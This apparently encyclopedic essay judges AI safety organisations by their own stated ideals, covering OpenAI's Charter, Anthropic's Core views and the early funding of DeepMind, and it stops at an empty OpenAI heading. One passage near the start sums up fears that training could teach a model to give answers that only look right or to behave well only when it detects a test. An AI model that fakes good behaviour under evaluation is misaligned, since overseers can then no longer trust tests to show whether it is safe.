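# Immanent critique of AI safety: judging the movement by its own ideals

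## What is AI safety, and what have its organisations promised?

AI safety is the research, advocacy and funding that aim to prevent serious harm, up to human extinction, from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the people who warned that such systems might kill everyone also helped to start the companies now racing to build them. Elon Musk called AI the "biggest existential threat to mankind" before he became a co-chair of OpenAI (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI saying they wanted to put safety first, and their company now competes with OpenAI for customers and investment. Critics say people like these helped to create the race they feared.

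One way to examine the charge is through immanent critique, a method of the Frankfurt School of social theory that judges a practice by norms it already contains. A critic can use it without sharing the fear of AI, by checking whether the organisations' practice contradicts what they professed. The exact wording of the labs' promises therefore matters, and some retellings overstate them.

### The danger the field has in view

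Most of the field's fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which TIME defines as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program without a body might meet TIME's definition but not OpenAI's, since it could reason as well as any person and still be no use on a building site. The choice of definition matters because one of OpenAI's promises applies only when a rival gets close to AGI.

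Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a good guide to why people expect such systems and why they worry about them. Models had improved predictably as developers gave them more data and computing power, a pattern that several of Anthropic's founders had helped to establish in 2019, and the company thought this would probably continue. The worry is that such systems would be hard to control. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and Anthropic compared the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is much harder than the reverse.

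Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by rewarding the outputs that human judges prefer. This works while the judges can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once the model knows more than they do, training may reward answers that only look right, or teach the model to behave well when it detects a test. Anthropic concluded that a model that passes even very hard tests might be safe or might only be pretending to be, and that tests alone will not show which.

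The extreme case is extinction, which could happen if a system far more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflict with human interests and people could not stop it. Nobody has a reliable figure for the likelihood. In the 2011 interview, Legg said the chance that badly made AI would cause extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and he doubted that anyone had a good estimate. In 2025 he and colleagues at the company, now called Google DeepMind, released a 145-page safety paper. Fortune (2025) noted that they still did not specify how AGI might lead to extinction. Most of the paper dealt with steps against what they called "severe harm". Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded" and that its work on AI development might bias it.

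The field counts competition among the dangers of AI, since a company that fears losing may test less and release sooner. Anthropic warned in 2023 of races that could push firms or nations into deploying untrustworthy systems. Legg had said in 2011 that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that AI gets harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race. A critic who accuses these labs of feeding a race is thus using their own account of what makes AI dangerous.

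### Who makes up the field

AI safety has no membership list or common leadership. One of its oldest parts is the rationalist community, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. It was debating superhuman AI when most academics ignored the subject. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, became a large source of money and staff. Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have paid for much of the work, and both also invested in Anthropic.

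The field also includes independent institutes, and the history of one suggests how close the parts of the field once were. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted OpenAI's press release on the website of the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, on the day OpenAI launched. A decade later, the institute was publicising survey results in favour of regulating or prohibiting superhuman AI. Academics have also moved between the camps. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, advised OpenAI at its start.

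Safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, work on the models directly. Some try to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Others build tests for deception or dangerous skills. Their findings may help make a product more useful as well as safer. Anthropic acknowledged this overlap when it reported a standing debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human preferences, was "really" safety research, given its commercial value. Anthropic sided with those who thought it was.

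Campaigners for a pause or a ban disagree most with the labs. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* quotes one of them, Connor Leahy, replying to Hassabis's proposal for an industry self-regulatory organisation: "We need to prohibit superintelligence, not give industry regulatory power." In the same exchange, Aaron Scher argued that an extinction threat only a few years away calls for a halt, and that evaluations and voluntary standards are not enough. Leahy and Scher share Hassabis's fear but reject his remedy, so it would make little sense to accuse them of breaking a promise that OpenAI made.

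The promises at issue come from particular organisations, mostly three frontier labs. Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-branded lab, meaning a frontier lab that gives safety as a main reason for its existence. OpenAI presented itself in much the same way at first, but DeepMind mostly did not.

### What the labs wrote

**OpenAI** grew out of a belief that somebody would build AGI regardless. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a message Sam Altman wrote before the company was founded. He said that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman imagined a project on the scale of the atomic bomb programme, with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world.

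In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. It also aimed to lead from the start. Its founders reasoned that because human-level AI could do immense good or damage, the world would need "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

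The version of that announcement on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely". It gives the founders' hope as AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that Conn posted at the launch, the phrase is "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that wording a day later. It is unclear when or why the word was removed. Withholding a dangerous model is consistent with the original wording but looks like a retreat from openness under the current one, so a fair critic should use the 2015 wording. Safety was also part of OpenAI's stated goal in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) compared with later, different versions of the mission. In them, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology".

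The 2018 Charter is more exact. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a trustee's duty to put someone else's interests first. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be that the project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

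In the next section of the Charter, however, OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Its promise to drop out of a race in time reconciles this aim with its stated fear of one. Anyone who faults OpenAI for becoming secretive also has to account for a less famous line in the 2018 Charter, where it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

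In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic explained that it mostly did not publish research that makes AI systems better at tasks in general "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Some critics read this as a promise not to advance AI capabilities, but the sentence only gives a reason for not publishing. Withholding research also achieves only part of that aim. It keeps rivals from copying a method, but a lab can still speed up the field by selling a strong product, because rivals then learn what is possible and what customers will pay for.

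Anthropic did address that second route, saying it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and reserved it for safety research ahead of any public release. By the time of the essay, in March 2023, it was deploying Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had shrunk.

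In the essay, Anthropic justified working at the frontier by arguing that the most serious safety problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this created a "difficult trade-off". It had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the best ones.

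Later in the text, Anthropic set out a stricter rule based on three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build it, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". The company held that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, because that scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It also said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. This plan became its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

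DeepMind said less about safety in its early public aims. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote that its mission since 2010 had been to answer the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". He mentioned safety only in reference to a research blog and to the field as a source of recruits, and expressed a general wish to work "thoughtfully and responsibly".

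Legassick and Harding (2017) announced a new research unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. They wrote that AI could be of extraordinary benefit, "but only if held to the highest ethical standards", and that DeepMind started from the premise that all AI applications should stay under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. Their examples of good work in the area included a study of racism in criminal justice algorithms, and they did not mention extinction.

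Legg was privately much more pessimistic than this. He told TIME that he used to raise the risks of AGI with people to see how they reacted, at a time when many found such talk "completely bonkers". But a founder's answers to an interviewer are not a company's promise. A critic can ask how Legg squares his career with his beliefs. His 2011 answer was that one can hardly make a thing safe before understanding what it is or how it will work, which is close to the case Anthropic made for frontier research twelve years later. It is harder to hold DeepMind as an organisation to promises of caution, because it made hardly any in these texts. Judging labs by their own words has the uncomfortable effect of favouring the lab that promised least.

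### Four kinds of statement

The labs' statements include aims, commitments and predictions, which bind them in different ways. Supporters also formed impressions from what leaders told them. The labs do not label their statements this way, but a critic who confuses these categories will accuse a lab of the wrong fault.

An aim is something the speaker wants to bring about or avoid, such as Anthropic's wish not to advance the rate of capabilities progress. A lab can miss an aim without doing wrong, because circumstances prevent it or because another aim outweighs it, as the need to study strong models might in this case. The lab is at fault if it neglects the aim, either by taking no serious steps towards it or by acting against it without considering what would be lost. The best evidence is how the lab acted when the aim required a sacrifice. If it abandoned the aim every time, that gives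 reason to doubt that it ever held it.

A commitment gives other people a claim on the speaker's future conduct. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is the clearest example because it uses the words "we commit". The clause is morally binding, whether or not a court would enforce it. Breaking a commitment is a breach of faith, and good intentions do not excuse it. The clause applies only if a rival is value-aligned, is close enough to AGI and accepts the help, and it does not specify who judges the first two conditions. OpenAI breaks its commitment if it keeps competing when these conditions hold.

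OpenAI could also let the commitment lapse before it comes due. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles for OpenAI in April 2026, leaving out the clause and not mentioning the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the Charter is still on OpenAI's website and Altman did not withdraw it. But OpenAI (2026) described the five principles in June as the ones that guide its work. The closest they come to the old clause is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The wording is now "we expect", where the Charter had "we commit". Altman promised in the same text to be transparent about when,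 how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain this change.

Altman's belief that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI was a prediction, not a promise. A mistaken prediction is an error of judgement, which honest people often make. It becomes blameworthy if the speaker did not believe it or refused to look at contrary evidence. Altman's prediction is hard to test because he acted on it. He helped to found a company that set out to build AGI, so the later progress of AI is not independent evidence that it would have come anyway.

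The hardest promises to pin down are impressions given to supporters. By several accounts, Moskovitz came away from talking with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing that the company had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train very strong models for research but release only second-best ones. An employee who had looked into the company's strategy before joining remembered a looser intention to think carefully about releases. The public record favours the looser version. Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement, excerpted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, gave the company's goal as research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and *Core views on AI safety* contains no promise to stay behind other developers.

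Amodei could still have misled people without saying anything false, by letting an investor or a recruit keep a mistaken belief that was useful to the company. Hopeful listeners may also have mistaken a description of current practice for a pledge, although this is somewhat less likely because two people reached similar conclusions from their own conversations. Conversations like these leave no text to check, so the judgement depends largely on whether Amodei knew what his backers believed and whether he corrected them.

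## How does immanent critique differ from other criticism?

Some philosophers reserve the term "immanent critique" for arguments that the way people pursue their ideals defeats those ideals. If such an argument is right, better behaviour may not be enough, and the ideals may have to change too. A critic who catches a lab breaking a promise also judges it by its own words, but these philosophers would not count this less ambitious criticism as immanent critique.

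For AI safety, the difference is largely in the evidence a critic needs. A critic can show that a lab broke a promise by comparing the text of the promise with a record of what the lab did. To show that a lab's efforts at caution made AI more dangerous, the critic also needs a causal account of how the lab's rivals responded, which is much harder to establish.

### Three kinds of criticism

Titus Stahl's *What is Immanent Critique?* (2013) discusses criticism of social practices and institutions, not of individuals. In his example, complaining that his friend John is late out of carelessness is social critique only if the lateness belongs to a custom or has social causes. By the same reasoning, criticising one engineer for forgetting a safety test is not social critique, but criticising a company's practice of skipping tests to meet deadlines is.

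External criticism judges a practice by a standard that the critic justifies independently of it. For example, a philosopher might work out what justice requires and then find a society unjust, or a believer might measure a society against the Bible. One difficulty, for Stahl, is that the critic seems to need access to some objective moral truth. Another is that the people criticised may not see why a standard so remote from their lives should matter to them. They are likely to respond "So what?", according to Heidegren's (2013) survey of the varieties of social criticism.

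Internal criticism avoids that reaction because it holds people to a standard they openly accept, and it assumes that they could meet it. In Stahl's example, the people who shape a country's foreign policy see themselves as defenders of human rights, but the country's actions disregard those rights. The critic needs no moral theory to point this out. Heidegren, drawing on the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, distinguishes hypocrites, who know that they fall short, from people who have not noticed and may be willing to do better once told. A lab whose leaders knowingly skipped a safeguard deserves a harsher accusation than one where nobody realised it had been skipped.

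Internal criticism is limited because consistency is a low standard. People can act unjustly without contradicting their own beliefs, and a lab that has promised nothing can still be reckless. Finding a mismatch between words and deeds also doesn't establish which of them should change.

Immanent critique, as Stahl defines it, also takes its standards from the practice, but uses them to judge both what people do and how they understand themselves, and aims to change both. Usage varies, and Heidegren treats "internal" and "immanent" as names for the same family. In Stahl's sense, though, the method needs answers to three questions. In what sense can a norm exist in a practice if it is neither a regular pattern of behaviour nor something the members consciously believe? How can a critic identify the norm when several might fit? Why should its existence give anyone a reason to act differently?

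Stahl approaches the question of existence through Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about what it is to follow a rule. English speakers correctly call both cakes and kind people "sweet", and would be wrong to use the word for a building's height. Their past usage does not settle which rule they follow, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. A rule in the speaker's head does not settle it either, because nobody can picture every future use of a word, and a general definition contains further words that need rules of their own. Yet words do have meanings, so rules must exist in some other way.

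Stahl's solution, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandom, is to look at how members of a community treat one another. A norm exists among them when each member recognises all the others as entitled to criticise him for departing from it, even if nobody can state the norm. If engineers at a lab accept a rebuke from any colleague for releasing a model without testing it, they share a norm of testing, even if no company document mentions one.

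This also suggests how a critic can find out which norms a group holds. The critic can read what people write about their ideals, but should also watch who objects to what, and which objections the others accept. Stahl notes that members of subordinate groups often describe their own practices in the terms of the groups above them, while their everyday reactions to one another follow quite different principles. Reading is mostly enough for the labs' published promises, but observation matters more for expectations that nobody wrote down, such as those that Anthropic's early backers took away from conversations. Stahl's explanation of why such norms should bind anyone is the most disputed part of his theory, and is better discussed once the method is clearer.

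### How the method developed

The method goes back to a problem about testing knowledge. In the introduction to *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel observed that any test seems to need a criterion, but that people whose claims to knowledge are being tested need not accept one the examiner brings from outside. Hegel answered that every form of knowledge already includes some idea of what would make it true. The examiner can therefore test it against that idea, and has little to do but observe.

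The first case in the book shows how this works. Someone holds that the surest knowledge is bare awareness of what is present, with no concepts added. When asked what he knows in this way, he can only say something like "now it is night". By noon that is false, and the word "now" turns out to fit any moment. He thought this was the most particular kind of knowledge, but he has found by his own criterion that it is the most general.

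Hegel drew two conclusions that later critics adopted. The first is that when a form of knowledge fails its test, the criterion fails too, so the test also examines the criterion. The second is that the particular way a view breaks down gives definite content to the view that replaces it. Much of the later hope for immanent critique rests on this second idea, that a contradiction can point towards its own remedy.

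Karl Marx moved the method from knowledge to politics. In a September 1843 letter to his fellow radical Arnold Ruge, included in *Letters from the Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*, he refused to confront the world with a ready-made doctrine and tell it to kneel. He wanted to "develop new principles for the world out of the world's own principles". His example was a dispute over whether political representation should follow the old social estates. Marx thought this dispute reflected a larger choice between rule by human beings and rule by private property. He argued that victory for the supporters of representation would also be their defeat, because a critic who brought out what they were really committed to could push them beyond their own programme.

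Marx also demanded that critics explain contradictions and not merely list them. Stahl quotes his complaint that "vulgar" critics find contradictions everywhere, like those who once dismissed the Trinity because one is not three. A serious critic would show how people came to believe in the Trinity, and likewise why the parts of a constitution are bound to conflict. Marx looked for the explanation in relations of power, and held that one group usually passes off its own view of a practice as an impartial description. By this test, even an accurate list of an AI lab's broken promises is vulgar criticism unless it explains what about the lab's situation keeps producing them.

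Hegel saw practices as developing according to their own concepts, so a contradiction in a practice indicated what should come next. Stahl thinks that Marx, having dropped this assumption, could show that a contradictory practice had to be overcome somehow, but not what should replace it. Marx expected the working class to know, and Stahl replies that the working class never existed as a unified agent.

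According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)*, Marx set the standard for later critical theorists by combining radical philosophy with a critique of the best available social science. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, the leading figures in the School's first generation, were less hopeful than Marx. Stahl reads Adorno as believing that modern society promises people the freedom to direct their own lives but is organised so that it can never keep that promise, and that people can feel this frustration even where no institution acknowledges it. Stahl objects that Adorno does not explain how this private experience could justify a demand on anyone else, and that his picture of social practices leaves no way for anything good to develop from them.

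Jürgen Habermas, from the School's next generation, made a sharper objection, which Stahl's *Immanent Critique* (2019) summarises. He argued that in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno became so suspicious of ideas that they could no longer distinguish reason from power. But they were giving reasons themselves, and if reasons are only power, readers have no grounds for accepting their argument.

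Habermas also worried in 1976 that if a society stopped believing in its old ideals, immanent critics could no longer appeal to them and expect agreement. The same can happen when a company rewrites its principles, as OpenAI did in 2026. Habermas responded by looking for norms that nobody can abandon. He thought he had found them in conversation, since people who sincerely try to reach agreement are already committed to not excluding relevant arguments. These norms are hard to escape but very general, and Stahl doubts that Habermas showed how to get from them to criticism of particular institutions.

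Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, was more concerned with the critic's relationship to the society he criticizes. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, lectures he gave in 1985, he described the conventional view of the critic as someone emotionally and intellectually detached from his society. Walzer compared this critic to an imperial judge in a backward colony, who applies advanced principles and has no other interest in the place. He preferred the "connected critic", who argues with his fellows from principles they share and wants their common enterprise to succeed. His examples included Gandhi and George Orwell.

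A safety researcher who resigns from a lab in protest fits this description well. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is foolish does not, but Walzer also allowed for outsiders who can enter imaginatively into local practices. Here that would mean reasoning carefully about what the fear would require of people who hold it. A sceptic can do that, but may not want the enterprise to succeed. Insiders might reasonably suspect his motives for that reason, but it does not make his argument worse.

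Walzer thought there was no final authority on what shared principles mean. The critic offers an interpretation, the members accept or reject it, and they can always reopen the argument. Stahl objects that this works only where people share a single moral foundation, which is rare in modern societies, and that it tends to favour whichever interpretation is already dominant. The objection has some force in AI safety, where people disagree about whether caution means building AI carefully or not building it.

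The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi offers the most developed recent version of the method. Susen (2022) explains in *Between Forms of Life and Immanent Criticism* that Jaeggi applies it to "forms of life", bundles of social practices through which people try to solve problems. In her version, a community's ideals may be fully at work and still produce the reverse of what people wanted from them, so the critic does not accuse the community of having abandoned them. Such contradictions show up as crises, which people resolve only by changing both the ideal and the reality. Jaeggi regards this as a learning process, in which the new arrangement keeps something of the old one and is shaped by what went wrong.

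Her approach relies on people being able to interpret their own norms and learn from failure. *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024), published in the philosophy journal *Critical Horizons*, challenges her approach on this point. It discusses practices that exclude subordinated groups from deciding what the practices' values mean. The public is in a somewhat similar position when a lab promises to benefit humanity and decides for itself what counts as a benefit.

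### How a norm can undermine itself

Rachel Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, uses the ideal of meritocracy to distinguish Jaeggi's kind of argument from ordinary internal criticism. Suppose people in a society believe the most talented should rise to the top, but birth still decides who succeeds. An internal critic says they are failing to live up to their ideal, and assumes they could live up to it, perhaps by ending nepotism or opening up the universities.

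An immanent critic looks at the meritocratic ideal itself, which holds that talent and work, not birth, should determine how people's lives go, and that unequal outcomes are fair so long as they result from talent. If everyone acts on this ideal, the talented earn more than others and use the money to help their children, for instance by paying for better schools. Those children start ahead and pass on an even larger advantage, until inherited advantage counts for more than talent. By following the ideal, people have created a society that is unjust by the ideal's own standard.

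Fraser offers this story about meritocracy as an illustration and does not vouch for it. Her general formula is that a norm N is self-undermining when adopting N gives rise to violations of N. There must be a violation, and adopting the norm must have caused it. If rewarding talent only made people anxious, that would be a drawback of meritocracy but not a violation of it. If birth decided success because employers ignored the ideal, that would violate the norm, but adopting the norm would not have caused the violation.

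She takes two further cases from critics of capitalism. The first, which Jaeggi draws from Hegel, concerns societies in which people are expected to earn a living and a place in the community through paid work. Their labour markets also tend to produce lasting unemployment, and so exclude some people from what they offer. The second comes from the political theorist Nancy Fraser. Businesses that seek unlimited growth depend on families and communities to raise and care for workers, but the pursuit of growth wears that care away and eventually damages growth too.

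It can be hard to tell a self-undermining norm from one that merely lacks a safeguard. A defender of meritocracy might propose a heavy inheritance tax and excellent public schools. If these stopped parents from passing on their advantages while talent still earned its reward, the failure would be correctable, and the internal critic would have been right. The immanent critic has to show that such remedies would fail, or would work only if people gave up part of the ideal. This is mostly a question of fact, and nobody can settle it by analysing the word "meritocracy".

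Even a sound argument of this kind leaves open what to do. People who accept the case against meritocracy could restrict what parents pass on, or they could stop believing that talent deserves larger rewards. Jaeggi holds that critics can construct a better norm by understanding exactly how the old one fails. Fraser thinks Jaeggi's account of how to do this is underspecified, and doubts that anyone can supply the missing details.

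Jaeggi understands why a critic confined to existing norms can seem able only to repair a society, not to transform it. In the eighteenth century, Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's education partly by saying that it made women better wives and mothers, which her readers already valued. Olympe de Gouges argued for it by saying that women were men's equals, a standard her readers would have had to adopt. Jaeggi's method would allow a critic to start from premises as familiar as Wollstonecraft's and reach conclusions as radical as de Gouges's.

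### Three charges against one lab

Imagine a lab whose founders believe that advanced AI is coming and that careful people should build it before careless ones do. Three critics might make the following charges.

| Kind of criticism | The charge | What the critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| External | No company may expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death without their consent. | That the moral principle is sound, and that the risk is real |
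| Internal | The lab promised to finish its safety tests before each release, and it released this model without finishing them. | That the promise was in force, that the lab broke it, and that the lab could have kept it |
| Immanent | To keep careless developers from leading, the lab builds stronger models; its rivals hurry to catch up, and the lab then cuts back its own testing to stay ahead. | That the lab acted on its norm, and that doing so caused the loss of caution |

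The external critic can ignore the lab's documents, since the charge would stand even if the lab had never promised anything. The hard part is defending the principle behind the charge. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, so the critic needs to explain what makes this risk different, and probably has to address its size.

The wording and date of the promise are crucial to the internal critic, because a lab may have changed its policy before the release. A broken promise is the easiest charge to prove and usually the easiest to answer, since the lab can apologise and finish its tests next time.

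The immanent critic has to defend a series of causal claims, each of which has a rival explanation. If competitors would have moved just as fast without the lab, it joined a race but did not speed it up. If the lab cut its testing to please investors rather than to stay ahead of careless developers, it neglected its norm, and internal criticism fits better. A useful test is to imagine the same lab under more sincere leaders. If they would have avoided the problem, the fault lay in the people, but if they would have felt the same pressure and done much the same thing, the fault is more likely to lie in the norm.

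The norm might also be destructive only when several labs hold it. A single careful developer with no competitors could lead and take its time. Once several labs each regard themselves as the careful one, each has a reason to overtake the others. A law or an enforceable agreement among the labs could then preserve the ideal by blocking the process that defeats it, as the inheritance tax was meant to do for meritocracy. If so, "careful people should lead" undermines itself only while no such law or agreement exists. That would satisfy Fraser's formula, but it is weaker than the systematic contradiction Jaeggi has in mind.

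Most critics of AI safety do not use the term "immanent critique", and a single complaint may contain all three charges. Separating the charges is still worthwhile because a lab can have a good answer to one but not to another.

### Does the method need an outside standard after all?

An immanent critic who shows that a norm defeats itself must still explain why that is bad. Fraser argues that incoherence is a fault only in agents, and that societies probably aren't agents. She also argues that, even if they are, the critic needs a principle to get from "this practice contradicts itself" to "this practice ought to change". One candidate is that societies ought to be stable and that contradictions make them unstable. Another is that societies ought not to raise expectations they cannot meet.

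Fraser then poses a dilemma. If the critic claims no authority for the principle, nothing follows from the contradiction. Few people would count a tyranny's instability against it, for example. If the critic does claim authority for the principle, someone can ask where that authority comes from. The usual answers are that the principle is a moral truth that holds independently of anyone's practices, or that reasonable people would agree to it under suitable conditions. Immanent critics have traditionally rejected both answers because their method was meant to avoid such outside standards.

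Stahl replies that people committed to a standard have some reason to conform to it, at least when no other considerations are in play. This is also his explanation of why norms within a practice should bind anyone. He tests it on a community that professes equality between the sexes while its members tolerate and even approve of the bad treatment of women. By his account of how norms exist, such a community has a norm of discrimination. Stahl accepts that its members have a reason to endorse that norm openly, but says it is very weak and that much better reasons, including moral ones, outweigh it.

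Fraser answers that those moral reasons are the kind of outside standard the method was meant to avoid. She also denies that endorsing a rule gives someone even a weak reason to follow it. Suppose she adopts, for no reason, a rule never to wear matching socks, and then notices one morning that hers match. She has no reason to take them off. It may be true that she ought not to endorse the rule while breaking it, but she can meet that requirement by dropping the rule. More generally, the claim that you ought not to endorse a rule without following it, plus the fact that you endorse it, does not imply that you ought to follow it. That conclusion would hold only if you ought to endorse the rule in the first place.

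This seems right about consistency. A lab that breaks a safety pledge can become consistent again by withdrawing the pledge, so consistency alone gives it no reason to prefer the safer course. But a public promise, unlike a private rule, gives other people a claim on the lab that it cannot cancel by changing its mind. The duty to keep promises is an outside standard in Fraser's sense, though the labs could hardly reject it while asking people to trust them.

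Jaeggi replies that norms have authority because they answer problems people face at a particular point in history, not because they are timeless. A practice already includes some idea of what would count as solving its problem, so a practice that prevents that solution fails on its own terms. People also cannot dismiss these norms as they might the rules of a game, because they are born into families and economies without choosing them.

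Fraser counters with an argument from the philosopher David Enoch. Suppose someone finds himself at a chessboard with no reason to play chess, and would be just as happy playing "shmess", a game like chess except that each player tries to get checkmated. He does nothing wrong by trying to lose, even though trying to win is part of what chess is. The norms of a practice have authority only over people who have a reason to take part in it, and being unable to leave does not give them one. In Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, a Handmaid must submit to sex with her master and cannot escape her role, yet she would do no wrong by resisting. Also, a frontier lab can stop building frontier models, so an argument about practices people cannot leave would apply less well to a lab than to a whole society.

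Susen questions Jaeggi's use of the word "solve", because the supporters of a dictatorship may say that it solves problems very successfully, and it is unclear who gets to decide. Jaeggi's best response is probably her idea of learning. People can often compare two arrangements and tell that the new one deals with a difficulty the old one could not, without having a final standard for judging all arrangements. But this still assumes that the difficulty was worth overcoming. Heidegren raises a related problem with her claim to start from justified norms. If people cannot realise a norm without contradiction, it is hard to see how the norm was justified before, except within a particular setting.

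Stahl could fall back on a more modest aim. He never claimed that immanent critique would tell people what to do all things considered, only that it can find unnoticed resources for improvement within practices. Fraser ends up close to this position. She thinks the most promising course is to keep looking for practical contradictions but stop insisting that the technique's authority comes from inside the practice. Critics could then use outside standards as other critics do, although that would be a considerable retreat for a tradition defined by doing without them.

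Critics of AI safety lose little by relying on premises from outside the movement. The one they need most is that human extinction would be a catastrophe, and the labs' founders have said so themselves. A critic who thinks extinction very unlikely can accept that premise and add ordinary duties not to deceive people or break promises to them. Whatever they think of the risk, critics have to show more than a contradiction between the movement's ideals and its conduct. If a lab's caution has contributed to a race, that is bad because the race may harm people, and the critic has to defend that claim too.

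## How far did the safety movement found, fund and staff the leading labs?

The charge that people who feared AI created the companies building it covers several kinds of involvement. Founders decide what a company is for, investors help it grow and sometimes get a vote, and employees do the work but can leave. Writers may inspire a founder yet have no say in the company, and may hate the result. People in the safety movement played all of these roles, but to different degrees at each lab. They founded Anthropic and supplied most of its early money. At OpenAI they supplied a grant, a board member and several leading researchers. Their part in DeepMind was smaller than many retellings suggest.

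### DeepMind

Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Yudkowsky had co-founded the conference in 2006 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, the philosopher Émile Torres writes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and that his real aim was a minute with Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced the two men, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023).

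Thiel and his venture capital firm became DeepMind's first major investors. They invested £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million, according to the New York Times investigation. Hodson also reports £1.4 million, out of a total of £2 million. Torres gives $1.85 million, which matches neither report.

Calling Thiel's investment in DeepMind safety money is a stretch. He paid for a conference where people discussed the dangers of AI, but in 2009 he told that same conference that his biggest fear was of the Singularity taking too long. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel invested partly because the company was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing further because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The movement contributed a venue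 and an introduction. These were useful to Hassabis, but he was willing to spend a year pursuing Thiel and might have found another way to reach him.

Tallinn is a better example of an investor who feared AI, since Yudkowsky's writing had convinced him of the danger. By Tallinn's own account, his investment fund skipped DeepMind's first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, though some accounts suggest that he and Thiel both funded it from the start. He could hardly have steered DeepMind with such a small stake.

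Musk also invested in DeepMind, for a reason connected with safety. According to *The control key* (2023), he told Hassabis that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor its work, which the money also helped to fund.

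The movement's strongest link to DeepMind was through Legg, who had contributed to Yudkowsky's online discussions for years and gave his 2011 warning about AI only a year after co-founding the company. According to the New York Times investigation, DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. They said little of this in the company's published aims, but they may have acted on it when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. One of Hodson's anonymous sources described a contract, drawn up by senior barristers, that would place any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

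### OpenAI

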